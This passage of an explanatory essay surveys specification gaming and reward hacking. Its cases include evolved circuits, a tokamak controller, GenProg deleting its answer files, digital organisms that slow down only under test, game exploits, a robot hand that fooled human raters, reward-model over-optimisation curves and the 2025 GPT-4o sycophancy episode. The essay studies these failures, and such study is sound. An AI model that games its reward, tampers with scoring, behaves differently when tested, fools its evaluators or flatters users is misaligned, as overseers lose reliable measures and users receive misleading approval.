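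This is a fairly clear but mild case of gaming. Layzell's gate worked almost perfectly when he scored it, but it relied on the oscilloscope he was measuring it with, which he did not intend to be part of the design. A later search, with more transistors and a different circuit encoding, found a gate that did not rely on the oscilloscope. This was fortunate, because Layzell had changed the encoding to prevent short circuits.

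The soldering iron case is harder to interpret. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. When the researchers set up the same circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so it may not have relied on a signal from the iron the way the radios relied on signals from the PCs. The researchers thought the circuit was sensitive to tiny disturbances in its power supply, which got through despite good equipment and extensive filtering.

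They also found that the circuit failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Their explanation was that the oscillation depended on some starting condition, such as a leftover electric charge, that only one switching sequence produced. Unplugging the iron may simply have knocked the circuit out of that state. This makes the circuit a fragile oscillator, but there is no good reason to think it was borrowing its signal.

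Even in the more reliable oscillators, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the circuit failed to oscillate, and they could not work out exactly how the circuits timed their oscillations.

Jason Lohn, who led a group at NASA working on evolvable systems, described a similar problem to Salon. In some experiments, someone had accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire, and repairing it often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

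### A circuit that worked on only one piece of silicon

Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator often appears in the same lists as the evolved radio. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), published in the proceedings of a 1996 conference, describes the experiment. Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used one small corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire.

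Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock, a counter or a capacitor, but Thompson provided none of these. The logic cells responded in billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasted a ten-thousandth of a second. The evolved circuit still distinguished the tones, with fewer components than a conventional design would need. It contained feedback loops that ordinary design rules forbid, and it used the chip's digital logic cells as analogue devices. Its timing seemed to depend on some subtle physical property, possibly stray capacitance. According to Layzell, some cells had no connection to the working part of the circuit, but the circuit failed without them.

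The circuit depended on the particular silicon on which it had evolved. It failed on another chip and even on a different area of the same chip. It also tolerated temperature changes of only about 5°C in either direction, compared with around 60°C for most commercial chips.

Whether this is specification gaming depends on what Thompson wanted. He had removed the usual design rules to see what evolution could do with the physics of the chip. The circuit did the task he set, and its use of unusual physical effects was part of what he hoped to find. If he had instead wanted a design that a manufacturer could copy, performance on one chip at one temperature would have been a poor proxy, and the search would have exploited the gap between that measure and his goal.

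On balance, it makes more sense to treat the tone discriminator as a circuit that failed to generalise. Thompson's circuit did distinguish the tones when he tested it, and on another chip it would have scored badly as well as failing at the task. The radio, by contrast, scored well without generating a signal, even on the day of the test and on the original motherboard.

One way to deal with the problem was to continue the evolution on the new chip, where the circuit needed relatively few further generations to recover. The other was to test every candidate on several chips, each at a different temperature, so that a circuit suited to only one of them would score poorly. Thompson was already working on the second approach when Layzell wrote in 1998. Layzell thought it was the only practical way to get reproducible circuits, but worried that it would also stop evolution from finding useful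 physical effects that engineers did not yet know about.

### A fusion controller that strained the machine

The borrowed signal did the Sussex researchers little harm. More was at risk in a project by DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, which used reinforcement learning to control a tokamak. This ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. Without active control, the plasma touches the wall, which cools the plasma and can damage the machine.

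In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced a set of conventional controllers with one neural network that adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it in a simulator and then ran it on the real machine without further training. The reward measured how closely the plasma matched targets for properties such as its current and the position of its edge, and the network received a large penalty if it broke certain limits, such as those on coil current. The simulator calculated electric currents, magnetic fields and the behaviour of the plasma. Degrave and colleagues do not list mechanical stress on the equipment among the quantities it calculated.

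In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders at DeepMind, described an early controller that kept the plasma stable for about two seconds. This surprised the physicists, partly because the controller used coils meant for a different purpose. Using them this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Engineers at the Swiss Plasma Center would never have designed such a controller, but Riedmiller's team had not known about the problem, so they had not ruled out such a strategy. The physicists asked the team not to use it again because they feared it would eventually break something.

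The controller did exactly what its reward described and kept the plasma stable, but it missed a requirement that the physicists took for granted. This case is more awkward than the radio because a better measurement of the plasma would not have revealed any fault. Someone who understood the machine had to notice which coils the controller was using.

Riedmiller says that the team fixed the problem by adding a constraint, which he paraphrases as "Do not use the coils in that way", and that the controller then found a different strategy. Dharna and colleagues say instead that the team removed the auxiliary coils from the controller's available actions. The published work fits Riedmiller's account better. Degrave and colleagues describe controllers that command all 19 coils, and so does a follow-up paper on the same machine, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*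 (2023). Degrave and colleagues did disable a coil in one experiment, but they say this was because its fast magnetic fields were unnecessary for the plasmas involved.

The main text of the 2022 paper does not mention the strain, so the story rests on Riedmiller's account. He was in a good position to know, but he does not say which coils were involved or how large the forces were. (Dharna and colleagues also attribute to him a remark about reinforcement learning exploiting everything it can to get reward. The interviewer, Robin Chauhan, said that, and Riedmiller agreed.)

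The repair seems to have held, since the controllers continued to work and a researcher in Lausanne later used one to produce a new plasma shape. But the constraint covered only a problem that somebody had already noticed. Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible in the reward so that the algorithm can find its own solution. Some of its solutions were welcome, such as combining two groups of coils that conventional controllers usually keep separate, but the same freedom let the early controller strain the machine. Degrave and colleagues also warn that training cannot guarantee that a controller will keep control of the plasma. For machines that could not tolerate a loss of control, they recommend a separate safeguard, such as an interlock or a simpler backup controller. An interlock could also protect against mechanical strain if engineers knew to measure it.

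## Simulators and games with gaps in their rules

A simulated agent has less around it to exploit than the evolved radio had, but the only physical laws in a simulation are the ones somebody coded. A simulated wall, unlike a real one, stops a robot only if the program checks for contact and pushes the robot back. If the check fails in some rare position, the robot goes through the wall.

People seldom find these gaps because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, they follow common sense and physical intuition even where a game doesn't enforce them, whereas an agent is constrained only by the rules that programmers implemented. Simulators also tend to run faster than real time, so a search can test far more candidates than it could in a laboratory. This speed is one of the main reasons to use simulators, but it also gives the search more chances to hit a rare flaw.

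### Simulated physics

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks that turned their joints. Lehman and colleagues recount that he wanted them to find ways of moving over land, and scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, rather than creatures with useful limbs. Some also somersaulted to keep moving.

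Tall creatures scored well because they could cover distance by falling over. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples without slipping, its middle moves about 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds that averages half a metre per second, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. The simulated fall was realistic, but the scoring didn't require a creature to produce its own motion. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring, so that it had already used up the energy of its starting position.

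Peter Krcah had more trouble with a similar problem when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures grew into towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a large "head" on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot high into the air, which improved the score almost tenfold without any jumping. Sims's repair worked better because it removed the energy that a tall creature could gain by falling, while Krcah's only changed which part of the body he measured.

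Other creatures exploited real errors in the physics. A simulator advances in small time steps, and Sims's first version used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. Take a block on a spring, with position x, speed v and natural frequency ω. For a time step of length h, the method calculates

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The block's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into this expression gives exactly (1 + h²ω²) times the old energy, so the block gains energy at every step even though nothing supplies it. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow block with ω = 1 gains about 1% in a simulated second, which is too little to notice. A block oscillating ten times as fast multiplies its energy by about 2.7 in the same time. Sims's creatures had powered joints instead of springs, but the same kind of error favoured fast movement, and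 some of them swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later found a loophole in a feature meant to save computing time. Their simulator used longer time steps for soft robots made of fewer cells. Evolution cut the robots down to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them back out, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the robots' minimum size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

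A flaw in a simulator can even give the worst design the best score. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and almost immediately got solutions with nearly perfect scores. These solutions braked so violently that the calculated force was sometimes too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

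Fixing one flaw in a simulator may only lead the search algorithm to another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The algorithm then found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

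### Tests that broken programs could pass

GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty programs. A programmer writes tests, and the fitness function counts how many of them each candidate passes. In one evaluation, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no elements out of order.

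An ordering test fails a list if any number is larger than the one after it, so an empty list passes. A complete test would also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Lehman and colleagues explain that people write tests with human programmers in mind, and few programmers would try to repair a sorting program by making it return an empty list.

Another experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, although they were still visibly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to every candidate. The empty list was reward gaming because it exploited an incomplete test. Deleting the files is closer to reward tampering because it damaged the means of scoring, so that broken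 programs then scored the same as repaired ones.

In a third project the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs in all these cases.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

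Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, evolved without a fitness function, but they got around a filter meant to stop them from replicating faster. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and therefore replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to harmful mutations, so whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

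Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They replicated quickly everywhere else, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test.

The organisms could evolve this behaviour without understanding the test. Ofria's test removed mutants that were fast everywhere but kept any that happened to stop on those particular inputs. The survivors then outcompeted slower organisms in the main population, so the test selected for the behaviour that defeated it.

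Ofria first gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. As the experiment ran, he removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors, so an organism could no longer escape by replicating slowly on one occasion.

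### A bug in Q\*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks to play Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, let each copy play one game, and combined the best 50 into the next network.

In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms, the algorithm found two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The agent received points for killing the enemy, and the game did not count the agent's death as a lost life, so it could repeat the trick. The second bug was new. If the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not move on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the agent gained a huge number of points by moving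 around apparently at random. The score display only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times before the run reached the researchers' limit on game length.

Lehman and colleagues say that the new bug raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The network reached that score only when the exploit worked, and it often failed. Over 30 test games, the best trained network averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is consistent with scoring close to a million in roughly a quarter of the games and very little in the rest. Each game started with a random number of idle moves, which may have disrupted the exploit's timing. The algorithm's other two training runs averaged only 16,673 and 5,137 points, so it evidently did not find the bug every time.

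Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the discovery among their contributions, but the average score is close to meaningless as a measure of how well the algorithm plays Q\*bert. Fixing the bug would make the score more informative, but researchers use these games to compare algorithms, and results from a fixed version could not be compared with older ones.

### Strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The two teams kept changing the problem for each other, whereas in Q\*bert the game stayed the same while the agent learned. At each step, every hider gained 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could move objects and lock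 them in place, but got no reward for doing so. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area. A hider that escaped and stayed hidden would then get 1 − 10 = −9 points for that step, worse than the −1 for being seen.

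With the boundary in place, the teams went through six strategies.

| Team | New strategy | Approximate games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Chasing and running away | Start of training |
| Hiders | Building shelters from locked boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers | Using ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders | Moving ramps to the edge of the area and locking them | 110 million |
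| Seekers | Riding on top of boxes to reach the shelters | 380 million |
| Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building | Later |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and "surf" the box to the shelter. They could do this because the program let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could move the box along with itself. The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

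Baker and colleagues kept surfing in the published experiment, counted it as one of the six strategies, and let the hiders find a defence. Under competition, the hiders learned to lock every box, but this only partly countered surfing. Teams with one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all, and the hiders' reward continued to fall even after they had learned the defence. A programmer could have prevented surfing by allowing agents to push themselves only while they were on the ground.

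Dharna and colleagues treat surfing as an exploit of the simulator. It is milder than running away with a wall, since the seekers did find the hiders and the game continued. Whether it matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. Baker and colleagues took it as evidence that competition leads agents to use tools in new ways, but a robot could not use this trick on a real box.

### Fireballs in a learned game

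David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into a different problem in 2018, when they trained an agent in a simulator made of neural networks. They trained one network to compress images from the video game Doom and another to predict what would happen next. Together these formed a world model, a learned imitation of the game. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, which can take much less computation than running the original environment.

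Monsters in the game shoot fireballs at the player. In early experiments, the controller found a way to move the agent that, in some games, stopped the monsters in the world model from shooting any fireballs. Even when a fireball had started to form, certain movements made it disappear. These movements have no such effect in the real game, so the policy would have failed there.

The network predicted the future from the player's movements and its own internal state. Ha and Schmidhuber had given the controller access to that state, which contains information that a person playing Doom never sees. The controller could therefore find movements that led the network into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions were poor and sometimes contained no fireballs.

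A flaw in a learned simulator is harder to repair than the bug that let a ramp go through a wall, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The errors are spread over all the situations that the training data covered badly, and a controller can raise its score by reaching those situations. The flaw is easier to detect, however. Anyone who ran Ha and Schmidhuber's controller in the real Doom would soon see fireballs, whereas the Q\*bert exploit worked in the real game.

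### Two exploits in StarCraft II

Two cases from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge show that fixing one problem may teach designers little about the next. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced the challenge in 2019 to test cooperation between agents in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier or vehicle on a team, and the team is supposed to defeat an enemy army.

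The designers rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields, so that agents could learn something before they won their first battle. But the shields of one race in the game, the Protoss, regenerate. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to damage the shields, let them recover, and damage them again, when they could have destroyed the enemy instead. This is the same kind of loop as in CoastRunners.

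Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enemy has 100 points of health and 100 of shields, and each point of damage earns 1 point of reward. Destroying it immediately earns 200. A team can earn an extra 400 by removing 80 shield points and letting them regrow five times before it destroys the enemy. If the designer subtracts 1 point for every shield point that regrows, the extra 400 disappears. This is the simplest form of the potential-based shaping described by Ng and colleagues, without discounting.

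The other exploit came from experiments without shaping rewards. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the challenge, recalls that rewards were rising and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the program controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at the game, then took control of the units and won battles for the agents. Samvelyan and colleagues changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

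Each repair fixed the behaviour it targeted, but neither would have prevented the other exploit. Penalising agents for regrown shields does not stop them from leaving the area. A designer could also remove the incentive to farm shields by rewarding only victory and not damage, but that would leave the boundary open. Dharna and colleagues say the boundary exploit came after the shield problem had been patched, while Foerster places it in the first experiments without shaping. The two exploits may therefore not have come from a single group of agents moving from one loophole to the next.

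A designer can check a patch by looking for the old behaviour, but has no equivalent check for an exploit that nobody has seen yet. In Foerster's case, the rising reward looked just like success. After the boundary repair, a victory at least meant that the trained agents had won it themselves.

### Two shortcuts in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon back to the surface. Agents achieve this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers often train them on the game's score, which increases when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a NetHack competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there instead of trying to progress.

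The same score can also produce nearly the opposite behaviour. In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained on this score rushed down into the dungeon before it was strong enough to survive there. It also killed its own pet in 99.4% of games, because doing so earned points and stopped the pet from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points.

Their own method, Motif, added a reward based on the general knowledge of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They showed the model pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which suggested better play. They used about 500,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model to score messages. To guard against loops, they divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. A second appearance earned one eighth as much as the first, and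 even endless repetition would earn only about 1.2 times the first reward in total.

They then combined this reward with one for the Oracle task, which an agent completes by reaching the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30% in the 2023 version of their paper, while Dharna and colleagues give 40%. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when the researchers examined the agent's behavior, they found that it almost never left the first level.

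The agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While the player is hallucinating, NetHack displays monsters as other, randomly chosen characters. The agent then approached a monster and avoided attacking it, even though the monster might attack. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually appeared as the Oracle. The success check tested only how the nearby character was displayed, so it marked the task complete.

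Waiting helps because the displayed character keeps changing. If a monster had a 1 in 400 chance of appearing as the Oracle on each turn (an invented figure), staying beside it for 100 turns would give a 22% chance of success.

Earlier agents could have used the loophole too, but they were very unlikely to find it. An agent trained only on the Oracle reward received nothing until it had found the right monster, survived the fight, eaten the corpse and stayed peacefully beside another monster at the right moment, so it had no reason to learn the earlier steps. General rewards for novelty did not help enough either. Motif rewarded intermediate achievements such as killing monsters, and its agents survived longer. Its reward model also gave high scores to messages offering the chance to eat a corpse, which probably made agents more likely to take that crucial step. Agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter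 version of Llama 2 completed the task much more consistently than those trained with the two smaller versions.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that combining two rewards can lead to unwanted behaviour even if each leads to acceptable behaviour separately. The term fits what they observed, but it somewhat understates the problem with the Oracle reward, which looked harmless by itself mainly because agents almost never earned it. Its check for success was faulty all along, and Motif produced the first agents able to expose the fault.

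Greater ability did not always lead to the exploit, however. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with almost no change in meaning, the resulting agent learned to go down and look for the real Oracle. They also fixed the task by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still solved this version in some games, though less often than the original.

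## Human and learned judges that rewarded appearances

Many of the failures in games and simulators began with a formula that left something out. One alternative is to let a person judge the results, since almost anyone can recognise a good backflip but few could write a formula for one. However, people can only judge what they see, so behaviour that only looks right can earn as much approval as correct behaviour.

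### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human judgements instead of a programmed reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each pair. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

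The trick worked because a flat picture contains little information about depth. Suppose the hand is 80 cm from the camera and the object is 20 cm behind the hand on the same line of sight (invented figures). The hand covers the object on the screen much as it would in a real grasp.

Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent learned to fool the evaluator, which is a fair description of the result. The agent could learn this without knowing that anyone was watching, because training reinforced whatever the evaluators approved, and covering the object is easier than closing the fingers around it.

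The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem but doesn't give a success rate for grasping after the change. A second camera at the side would probably have worked too. Either fix improves the evaluator's view without changing the training method, so the agent could still exploit anything else the evaluator can't see.

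The theoretical paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* uses the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where an AI trained to look good to a person appears to perform better than it does. It proposes interpreting the person's feedback using a model of what they believe. For example, in the grasping task, the program would have to account for the evaluator's belief that a hand covering the object was holding it.

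### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People can't watch everything an agent does during training. The agent that learned to backflip accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, while its evaluator spent less than an hour on feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. Their method repeats four steps:

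1. The agent acts, and the program selects pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.

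The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are A and B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

With totals of 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first clip. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is about 0.31 for the first clip and 1.31 for the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the model more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons.

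The method often worked well. In a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The backflip took about 900 comparisons. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

The agents did worse when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the Atari game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, and the agent then reached situations those clips did not cover.

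Collecting comparisons throughout training helps with this problem, because a person can see the endless rally and rate it lower. It would not have helped with the robot hand, because the evaluators would have kept approving new clips of the hand in front of the object, and the reward model would have learned their mistake more accurately.

### Stories that ended in weddings

OpenAI researchers trained a GPT language model to write text that a second model would rate as positive in sentiment, but accidentally trained it too hard to maximize that score. Whatever opening they gave it, the text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended its story, inserted a section break, and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

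The sentiment model probably scored weddings higher than any other happy event. It measured only how positive the text was, not whether the ending suited the opening, so the same ending was best for every story. A reward model that scored how well the text answered a request would have favoured different endings for different requests.

This kind of judge also can't detect repetition. Someone who reads one story about a wedding may find it charming and notice the problem only after reading several. A reward model that scores each text separately can't penalise an ending for appearing in all the others. This case comes from an informal account with no published scores, so it illustrates the problem well but is little help in determining how much training was too much.

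### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as training raises the score a reward model gives them. People would have had to make a very large number of judgements, so the researchers replaced them with another reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

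Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

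The experiments optimised the proxy score with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a question and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved the answers. For each answer the optimised model gives, one divides its probability under that model by its probability under the starting model and takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. If optimisation restricted a model to a particular 1% of its original answers, without changing their relative frequencies, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6.

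Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the improvement over the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly speaking, α describes the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was d(α − βd), with different constants. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope becomes infinite.

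The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. With the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at log d = 2, so d = e², or about 7.4. At the peak, the formula simplifies to R = βd, which gives a gold score of about 1.48.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
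| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

Someone who stopped at the peak would have a much better model than the original. If they kept going because the proxy score was still rising, they would lose the whole gain by d = 20.1 and then end up with a model worse than the original.

The peak is very sensitive to β. If a better reward model lowered β from 0.2 to 0.15 and left α unchanged, the peak would move to d = 20.1 and the gold score there would roughly double, to 3.01. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had lower β while α stayed almost constant, but the numbers in this example are too simplified to be a forecast.

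### Why the score falls

Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average will then be only one point better on average. Answers with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the difference in score.

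Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the relationship no longer holds. The agent in the learned version of Doom exploited its simulator in a similar way.

One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. So the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions, and the gold model is an imperfect judge too.

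The experiment's main limitation is that it measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not between the gold model and what people want. If a real evaluator had the same blind spot as the people who watched the robot hand, the experiment would count the resulting behaviour as a success. Gao and colleagues also say that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

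A common remedy is to add a penalty during training for moving too far from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Training reward models on more comparisons helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

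### Later tests of the curve

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fitted these methods well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so the results rely on one model's judgement of another.

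Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how improvement depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, the data increases 500-fold, but the square root of log M rises by only about 40%.

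Their theory also suggests that the limit on optimisation, measured by KL divergence, should grow with the square root of log M. A lower limit wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. For the smallest reward model, the data barely distinguish this rule from growth in proportion to log M, as both explain about 99% of the variation. The evidence for the square root is better for the two larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, so they still need to test the rule on models trained by reinforcement learning and on human judgements.

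### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after changing how it rewarded its models. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. In two public accounts, OpenAI said that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

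The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

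Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record whether someone liked an answer when they read it. A person who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brave, then find out months later that the advice was bad. The ratings are therefore a reasonable way to detect mistakes that users notice immediately, but a poor way to measure the quality of advice whose consequences come later.

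OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly had the same weakness. Its offline evaluations, which test a model before release, generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. It decided to launch because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

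By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback removed the faulty update but left open how to use the feedback buttons safely in future. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

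Sycophancy had appeared before that update and in other models. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists it among the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, along with stock phrases and excessive apologies. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, so collecting more ratings may not fix the problem. Public votes between chatbots, such as those on Chatbot Arena, can reward pleasing answers for the same reason.

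### Testing the judges

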